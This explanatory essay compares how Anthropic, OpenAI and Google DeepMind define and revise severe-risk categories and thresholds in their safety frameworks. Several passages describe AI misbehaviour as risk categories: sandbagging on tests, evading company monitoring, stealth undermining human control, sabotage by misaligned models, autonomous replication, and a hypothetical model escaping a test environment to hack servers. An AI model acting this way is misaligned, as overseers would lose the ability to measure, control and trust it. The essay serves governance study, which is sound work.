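# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Categorise Severe AI Risks: Their Safety Frameworks Compared

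## The three frameworks and their vocabulary

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe harms its most capable models might cause, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add as the models improve. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, the maker of the Gemini models, the Frontier Safety Framework.

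The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company tried it that September. That company was Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a changelog that begins on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023. The version list in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, starts on 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish protocols of this kind, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. OpenAI's current version, version 2 of April 2025, is the oldest of the three now in force. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging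 Face breach* that the company is replacing it.

The first versions were voluntary and centred on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that keep the risk acceptable. Such a promise is practical because people who disagree sharply about when or whether dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what a company should do if they do.

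Since then, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as METR notes, so the frameworks are less voluntary than they were. Anthropic also loosened its commitments in February 2026. It now lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. The strength of the commitments therefore varies between the three documents, and sometimes between two rows of the same table.

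### The five parts of an entry

Each framework contains a list of threat domains. A threat domain is a class of severe harm, or of capability leading to it, that the company assesses separately, such as cyber attacks. When the company has also defined a level of capability whose crossing calls for stated safeguards or a stated assessment, the domain is a tracked category. (OpenAI uses the same words, capitalised, as its own official label.) The entries differ a good deal in layout, but a reader can take nearly any of them apart into the same five pieces. An invented entry shows how:

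> **Counterfeit medicines**
>
> If a model can guide a small criminal group with no pharmaceutical training through making fake medicines that could kill thousands of people, we will not release it until our filters reliably block such requests.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What goes wrong | Poisoning by fake medicines |
| Actor | Who gets the help, or whether the AI itself acts | A small criminal group with no pharmaceutical training |
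| Capability level | What the model must be able to do | Guide the group through the whole process |
| Scale of harm | How bad the outcome must be to count | Thousands of deaths |
| What follows | What the company does once a model crosses | No release until the filters work |

Changing any one part changes the promise, even if the heading stays the same. If trained chemists replace the untrained group, a model that only explains known recipes may no longer cross the line, because the chemists already know them. Lowering the scale from thousands of deaths to dozens means the company has to act in many more cases. If "we will not release" becomes "we will consider further measures", crossing the line commits the company to very little.

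The real documents arrange these parts differently. The table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the scheme, with one column each for the capability, the threshold, the harm and the required safeguards. A footnote defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic combines hazard, actor, capability and scale in a single description and uses the other two columns for its own plan and its advice to the industry. Google DeepMind's entries are the shortest, at about a sentence each, usually with a recommended security level beside them. A general procedure elsewhere in the document covers the other consequences of crossing a threshold.

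The actor needs the most care because it differs between entries. In entries about weapons, it is usually a person or group with a given level of skill and budget. In entries about automated AI research (AI systems doing or greatly speeding up AI development), the people who get the help are often the company's own staff. OpenAI's lower threshold for this risk, for example, is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In Anthropic's entry on misaligned systems, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, the AI itself might do the damage.

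### Thresholds and uplift

The third part is the capability level, which the companies call a threshold. At this level, a framework calls for more safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. Thresholds are described in words rather than as test scores, though test scores are evidence of whether a model has reached one. Google DeepMind's procedure for checking this is the clearest. Its staff run "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threat scenarios, and set an "alert threshold" a little below the real one to allow for progress between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the real threshold and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far from the real threshold, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

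Someone at the company that built a model is the first to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic has gone further and no longer names the deciding tests in advance, because it says the field is moving too fast. METR's survey found that two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks. That makes a crossing easier to check, but the result depends on how well the benchmark tracks the danger.

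Many thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability a person or group gains from using a model, measured against a stated baseline without it. In the invented entry, suppose that out of a hundred untrained groups, two would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, eight with the chatbots of 2023, and ten with the new model. The same model then adds eight successes if the baseline is textbooks and a search engine, but only two if the baseline is the chatbots of 2023.

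The three companies choose different baselines. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. These two baselines are probably close in practice. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so help those models already gave does not count as uplift. Its entry on non-novel weapons uses the phrase "significantly help" without stating a baseline.

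All of the stated baselines are fixed in the past, which seems sensible. With a moving baseline, each new model could look harmless simply because its competitors were already as dangerous. However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, it may still consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them.

### Three sets of names

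Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) is the best-known label and the most likely to mislead, because its meaning has changed. In the 2023 policy, ASL referred both to models and to the safeguards around them. From October 2024 it meant only groups of safeguards, and the capabilities that required them had separate names, such as "CBRN-3" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has used ASLs to describe the protections it maintains on existing models, and no longer to prescribe what future models will need. Anthropic says a fixed list of controls proved "overly rigid". ASL-3, for example, now refers to a set of protections that includes automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, access controls for trusted users, and security measures against theft. The current capability table has four rows, with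 plain titles instead of numbers: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains.

OpenAI has two levels of capability in each Tracked Category. High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a qualitatively new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. In all three categories, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also describes safeguards as "meeting High standard", so "High" can refer to either a model's capability or its safeguards.

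Google DeepMind's main unit is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. For CBRN, both levels concern uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios and differ only in the scale of harm. So far, TCLs exist for CBRN and for the combined domain of machine learning research and misalignment, while cyber attacks and harmful manipulation have only CCLs.

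| Company and label | What the label names | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL | Protections now in place | Nothing by itself; it describes current practice |
| Anthropic: row in the capability table | A capability, or a way of using AI | The company's own plan, plus a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI: High | A capability | Security controls, and safeguards before release where misuse is the danger |
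| OpenAI: Critical | A capability | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind: TCL | A capability, for significant harm | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, in proportion |
| Google DeepMind: CCL | A capability, for severe harm | The same with a safety case added, and a recommended security level |

Each framework's terms have no exact equivalents in the others, and the same number can mean different things. The "3" in ASL-3 identifies one of Anthropic's packages of safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 3 for one of its research thresholds, but that "3" comes from a scale by RAND, a US research institute. The scale rates how well a developer protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In "Cyber uplift level 1", level 1 is the only level Google DeepMind has defined for that domain.

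### The rule and the finding

Each framework sets thresholds, and the companies publish their findings on whether a given model has crossed one in separate documents, which can be called model reports. These include system cards and model cards, which accompany a particular model; Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reports; and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all of the company's publicly deployed models together, along with some internal ones. A finding can change while the threshold stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did, making it the first model to receive that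 designation.

Two findings under one rule can also look contradictory. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case from November. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. One day later, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Both could be right under the rule's wording. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, so an expectation about future models is enough. The system card was about one model, while the filing was about where the company thought its research was heading.

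Outsiders can also interpret the same rule differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why the list of domains matters

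A company that finds a dangerous model safe enough to use should support that finding with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers can write one for a single-purpose machine by going through the ways it can fail. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways for this, because people can ask it for almost anything, so the companies argue safety one domain at a time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does this at length. Its part on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the dangers that matter.

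Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its TCLs or CCLs an acceptable risk for further development and release, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities needed for serious harm. This reasoning holds only if the list of domains is complete. If a danger is not on the list, there is no threshold for a model to cross, so nobody has to write a safety case about it. All three companies say that they handle further risks outside these frameworks, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must include an overall assessment as well as the separate ones. But those other policies do not carry the same promise to stop.

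Arguing that a model is safe one domain at a time has a weakness even when the list of domains is complete, because a risk in one domain can undermine the safety argument in another. OpenAI warns in its cybersecurity entry that a model able to act on its own for long periods and evade the company's monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A safety case for biological weapons that relies on that monitoring would therefore also depend on the safety case for cyber attacks.

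## What makes a risk a tracked category

A company sets thresholds only for the risks on its list, so how it chooses those risks matters a great deal. OpenAI publishes a five-part test, Google DeepMind describes a method, and Anthropic states its criteria in its Risk Reports rather than in its policy.

### Getting onto the list

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category when the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw in part on a framework by Meta:

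1. Plausible: there is a causal route by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale OpenAI has set.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

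Measurability differs from OpenAI's other criteria because it concerns the company's tests, not the danger. OpenAI keeps nuclear risks off its tracked list despite the scale of harm a nuclear explosion could cause, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and citing physical barriers such as access to fissile material. A domain can therefore be missing because the danger is small or because the tests are poor, and the list does not show which.

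The net-new criterion is easier to meet than its name suggests. Poisoning and hacking existed before 2021, but they still count as new if AI makes them far cheaper or possible for people who could not have managed them before.

OpenAI uses judgment in applying the criteria. It tracks AI self-improvement as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, reasoning that a hard-to-track acceleration in AI could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict. This argument for severity is indirect, and the harm OpenAI lists beside the High threshold for self-improvement includes no deaths or dollar losses, only a warning that its investments in safety and security must be well advanced by then.

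Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. For example, one path to a long blackout might involve finding a flaw in a power company's control software, writing code to exploit it and staying hidden until the attack. If criminals can already buy good tools for staying hidden, the model needs only the first two abilities, and the threshold should require only those.

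This method locates a threshold within a domain but does not determine which domains to examine. To choose domains, Google DeepMind considers a wide range of risks, using its own taxonomies and expertise as well as outside research, and picks the areas where early research suggests that serious risks are most likely. Outsiders who think a domain is missing have no checklist to cite. Weak measurement does not exclude a domain either. The company tracks harmful manipulation, although it describes research on the severe risks in that domain as "nascent".

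Anthropic's policy has a table of four threats but no test for adding a fifth. Anthropic must state in each Risk Report its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and must always assess the four in the table. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic prioritises threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood and in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. It compares each scenario with history, and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic also asks whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat is hard to spot early, which makes prevention more important.

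Anthropic's criteria rank threats, whereas OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, so a very large harm can rank high even if it is unlikely. Under OpenAI's approach, strength on one criterion can't make up for failing another, so a severe, new and plausible harm is not tracked if it is slow and reparable, however likely it is.

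The difference is clearest for cyber attacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind track but which have no separate category in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The blogger thezvi found this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but acknowledged the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. In a proposal for government regulation, however, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

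### How much harm is enough

Only OpenAI puts numbers on its general threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately uses this plain meaning instead of the figures in laws such as California's. On a literal reading, a nerve-gas attack that killed 3,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold but fall well short of Anthropic's.

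Anthropic is more specific in some rows of its table. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the bar is an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. For misaligned AI systems, the harm is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, even if the sabotage itself hurts nobody. The February report gives the example of a 50% proportional increase, which would raise a 2% chance of catastrophe to 3%.

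Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm, but gives no figure for either where it sets out its process and thresholds. Its two CBRN levels differ only in the scale of harm, so the company must use its own judgement to decide which one a model has reached.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each still set their own bar for which risks to track, though it is not obvious that companies should do this alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, treats acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit as a question for inclusive public discussion.

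### Below full tracking

Each company has, or has had, a place for risks that it takes seriously but does not fully track. OpenAI has five Research Categories, including nuclear and radiological threats and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI says these need more work on threat models or measurement. Others matter because they could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. In sandbagging, for example, a model performs worse on a test than it could.

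OpenAI promises to study these areas and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It lists potential responses, some of which would tighten the rules for tracked risks. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would find a way around it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. If a model has High capability in a tracked domain and can act for long periods without direction, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

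Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Tracked Capability Level. A model that reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness might have enough information about its own deployment, and be good enough at evading basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk, including from its own internal use.

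Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory" because the science is uncertain and the definition may change substantially. The threshold is not a lower tier, since a model that crossed it would still need a safety case, and the recommended security level is the same as for CBRN and cyber attacks.

Anthropic has used two categories that fall short of a full threshold. In October 2024 it replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically raise the safety standard as the old threshold would have. Anthropic explained that the capabilities did not need ASL-3 protection at the levels it had first considered. Its policies of that period also listed capabilities under investigation, such as cyber operations, for which it had not yet set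 a threshold. The current table has only full thresholds, although Anthropic says that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

### What crossing a threshold sets off

At OpenAI, the requirements for a model that reaches High vary by domain. A model that is High in biology and chemistry needs strong security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs both of these, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that is High in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

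Critical is simpler on paper, since the halt on development applies in every domain. Version 2 of the framework leaves the Critical standard for safeguards blank. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the level, but Astra reached it before the update. In August 2026, when Astra's status was still uncertain, OpenAI announced work to secure its research environments, monitor its models' written reasoning and align the models better. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was thus working out what Critical requires when it already had a Critical model, which advance thresholds are meant to prevent.

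Google DeepMind recommends the same security levels for all three misuse domains and higher levels for research. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Threshold | Security level | Google DeepMind's main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | 2+ | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
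| Cyber uplift 1 | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation should limit the damage from theft |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and social defences can work |
| Machine learning research acceleration 1 | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though much of the speed-up comes from whole systems, not the weights alone |
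| Machine learning research automation 1 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far stronger capabilities |

Google DeepMind's security levels depend on what a thief could do with the model weights, weighed against the cost of protecting them, so a model that helps with nerve gas gets a lower level than one that speeds up AI research. The levels are recommendations for the whole field. Google DeepMind may use a lower level if its security matches that of comparable models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It requires deployment safeguards for misuse risks only before external release, and for the AI research thresholds also before high-risk internal use. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt, so training can continue as long as the company considers security adequate.

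The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry widens as models become more capable. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 but plans protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, which it says does not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development, but declines to guarantee that AI this advanced would be safe.

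A model that crosses the automated-research threshold still counts as "highly capable" under the policy, so any Risk Report that covers it and has significant redactions must go to an outside reviewer. When a model crossed the equivalent threshold under the previous policy, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

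In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi goes further and no longer takes any threshold in these frameworks literally, expecting companies to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. thezvi proposes a much higher bar for changing a rule while a release is pending.

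All three companies also take account of what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than that developer and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind's allowance for other public models can have a similar effect. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has not matched them.

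### Weapon, capability or cause

The companies also differ in whether they sort risks by weapon (biological, nuclear), by what the model can do (hack, automate research) or by cause (a person misusing the model or the model itself going wrong). Google DeepMind sorts by cause first, with CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation under misuse, and research and misalignment in a separate part. OpenAI sorts by weapon and capability, and considers cause only when it chooses safeguards, where it treats a malicious user and a misaligned model separately. Anthropic's table mixes all three, with two rows for weapons, one for a capability and one for a cause.

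These choices determine which category an event falls into. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company's servers without anyone asking it to. OpenAI would classify this under cybersecurity, where the High threshold already calls for safeguards against misalignment. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is about people misusing models, so the event fits better under stealth and situational awareness. Anthropic would classify it under misaligned systems if it could raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

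One drawback of sorting risks by cause is that the cause may be disputed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the ways a model might sabotage an organisation. thezvi objects to the August report's exclusion of honest mistakes because the failures at OpenAI that led up to its models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face mostly involved incidental harm.

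### A test case: fifty billion dollars of fraud

Suppose criminals use AI agents to run investment scams and take 5,000 dollars from each of ten million people, a total of 50 billion dollars. Under OpenAI's criteria, the route to harm is plausible. The risk can be tested, though imperfectly, since a model's success at persuading study volunteers to hand over money would only roughly predict real losses. The fraud is also net new if a small gang could not have run it at that cost in 2021.

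The fraud fails the severity criterion because 50 billion dollars is at most a quarter of "hundreds of billions". However, the definition does not specify the period over which to count losses, and at 50 billion dollars a year they would reach 200 billion in four years. The fraud fails the last criterion more clearly. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the total builds up gradually, which gives banks and police time to respond, and money can be repaid. Losses ten times as large would meet the severity criterion but still fail this one. If the fraud set off a sudden run on the banks, however, it might meet both.

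Google DeepMind could classify the fraud as harmful manipulation, or as a cyber attack if the criminals broke into accounts. The company would also decide whether 50 billion dollars of harm is severe. "Significant" seems the natural word, but neither domain has a Tracked Capability Level, so no threshold would apply to a harm of that size.

Anthropic's ranking by expected damage offers the strongest case for including the fraud. If the fraud is certain to happen, its expected damage equals that of a one-in-two-hundred chance of a ten-trillion-dollar catastrophe. But the Risk Reports cover only catastrophic risks, and this fraud would not destabilise any global system. Fraud also gives plenty of early warning, which makes prevention less urgent under Anthropic's criteria. The company treats it as ordinary misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven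 areas in which the company disrupted harmful activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The scammers might lose their accounts, but only after the fraud had started. None of the three frameworks would have held back the model's release.

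## How the categories changed from version to version

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, so a model that could defraud millions of people by talking them out of their savings might have reached a threshold. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Such changes are common. The three companies have published fifteen versions of their frameworks since September 2023, nine of them Anthropic's.

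The table lists the versions by date, with short descriptions instead of the official headings. "Same" means the company kept the list from its previous version.

| Date | Version | Categories listed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Sep 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Catastrophic misuse, starting with biological weapons; autonomous replication | First version |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI beta | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | First version, with four levels from Low to Critical |
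| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research | First version |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | CBRN weapons; AI research | AI research is new; autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | CBRN; cyber; machine learning research; deceptive alignment | Autonomy goes; biosecurity widens to CBRN; deceptive alignment is new |
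| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Same | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold becomes two |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Persuasion goes; nuclear and radiological threats move to a lower tier; model autonomy breaks up; only High and Critical remain |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Same | No change to categories or thresholds; ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider |
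| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Harmful manipulation is new; deceptive alignment gets a new name |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research in key domains | Complete rewrite; radiological and nuclear weapons go; sabotage is new |
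| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Same | New wording for the automated-research threshold |
| 17 Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | The last two domains become one; Tracked Capability Levels are new |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Same | Oversight rules only |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Same | New threshold for novel weapons |
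| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Same | New wording again for automated research |

Anthropic's version count is high partly because it numbers small edits. Version 3.2, for example, mostly gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. OpenAI has changed its list of risk categories only once in three years.

### Seven kinds of change

The entries in the last column fall into seven kinds:

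- Adding: a company sets a threshold for a domain that had none. Google DeepMind did this for harmful manipulation in September 2025.
- Removing: a company stops tracking a domain and gives it no other place in the framework. OpenAI did this to persuasion in April 2025.
- Splitting: one category or threshold becomes several. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.
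- Merging: several become one. Google DeepMind combined machine learning research and misalignment in April 2026.
- Renaming: the heading changes and the thresholds stay. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment" and kept the two levels beneath it.
- Moving to another tier: the domain stays in the framework, but a crossing has different consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its Research Categories.
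- Redrawing a threshold: the heading stays, but the capability, the actor or the scale of harm changes. Anthropic did this for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

A single edit can combine several of these changes. OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts, moved two of them to a lower tier and renamed the third. Redrawing is the easiest change to miss because the headings stay the same. Anthropic's headings have not changed since February 2026, but the company has since reworded two of its four thresholds, one of them twice.

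### Where the departed categories went

Autonomous replication was a threshold in Anthropic's framework until October 2024 and a checkpoint until February 2026, and it no longer has its own entry. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the table, dropped the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and added a row on novel weapons. Cyber operations never had a threshold, but Anthropic listed them as a capability under investigation from October 2024 until February 2026.

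OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and has not restored it. Harmful manipulation, which is closely related, appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May. OpenAI split model autonomy into AI self-improvement, which it tracks, and two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. Nuclear and radiological threats are also a Research Category.

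In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed its autonomy category, and no category of that name replaced it. It made biosecurity part of CBRN in the same month. Deceptive alignment became misalignment in September 2025, and Google DeepMind combined misalignment with machine learning research in April 2026.

All three companies once had a threshold for autonomous replication, but none of them has one now. The three thresholds were in force together from May 2024, when Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework, until October 2024, when Anthropic published its second.

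### Whether the lists are converging

The number of domains that all three companies share depends on what counts as a match. Only two of the frameworks existed at the end of 2023: Anthropic's and the beta that OpenAI (2023) released that December. They overlapped on biological weapons and autonomous replication. The table gives the three-way counts since then.

| What counts as a match | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
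|---|---|---|---|
| The same heading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same hazard, with a threshold at all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same hazard, including lower tiers | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first row is all zeros because the companies never use the same name for a risk, even one they all track. For example, Anthropic currently calls the risk of AI systems speeding up AI development "automated R&D in key domains", OpenAI calls it "AI self-improvement", and Google DeepMind includes it in a domain on machine learning research.

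The two hazards in the second row, biological weapons and automated AI research, have been the same every year. In 2024, however, OpenAI covered automated AI research only as one part of a broader category, model autonomy.

The third row also counts checkpoints, Research Categories and capabilities under investigation. In 2024 this adds cyber attacks and autonomous replication. By the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had dropped autonomy, leaving cyber attacks as the only addition. In 2026 the row loses cyber attacks because Anthropic no longer lists them. It gains misalignment, but only on a generous reading that treats OpenAI's Research Categories on sandbagging and undermining safeguards as a match.

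No domain matches today if the actor and the scale of harm must also be the same. For automated research, for example, Anthropic's threshold is replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's lower threshold requires only the equivalent of a good assistant for each researcher.

On this evidence, the lists are not converging. They have all included the same two hazards since October 2024, but the other categories have changed. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added the related category of manipulation that September. The documents are more alike in form. METR found shared elements such as conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and arrangements for accountability, but noted that each policy takes a distinct approach.

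### Learning or loosening

METR lists a promise to keep updating the policy as a common element of these frameworks, and the companies treat revision as normal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced version 2, describes the framework as a living document. Critics suspect that companies make some updates to avoid the consequences of reaching a threshold. This is hard to settle from the text alone, because a company may make the same edit whether it has learned something or wants more leeway.

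Anthropic has published the fullest reasons for its changes. When it downgraded autonomous replication to a checkpoint, it also said that it had set the 2023 threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It argued that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

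One way to sort the changes is to ask whether a model that would have crossed the old threshold would still cross the new one, with the same consequences. Crossing the autonomous replication threshold stopped automatically raising the required protections, so that change was a loosening, though it may well have reflected learning too. The consequences also changed for persuasion. Under the beta Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not release a model rated High for persuasion until it had reduced the risk, but the framework has had no such rule since April 2025.

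Other changes added thresholds. With Anthropic's AI research threshold of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and Tracked Capability Levels, a model that would once have crossed no threshold may now cross one. So the lists, at least, don't show a steady weakening overall.

The critics' best example is the automated-research threshold, because Anthropic has published three wordings of it since February 2026. The first referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic said this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of AI progress, and in April it chose the second meaning. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed.

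Both times Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, as Anthropic notes in the policy, so the threshold would have been met sooner under the productivity reading. Anthropic's reason is coherent. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI progress feeds on itself, and a steady trend does not show that. It also concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". As a result of these choices, however, AI could do a very large share of Anthropic's research without meeting the threshold.

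The blogger thezvi, who expects this kind of rewording, could cite this history as evidence. It does not prove the charge, because Anthropic published no finding that a model had crossed the threshold as previously worded. But whether one had was an open question, given the doubts METR's reviewers raised about the July models.

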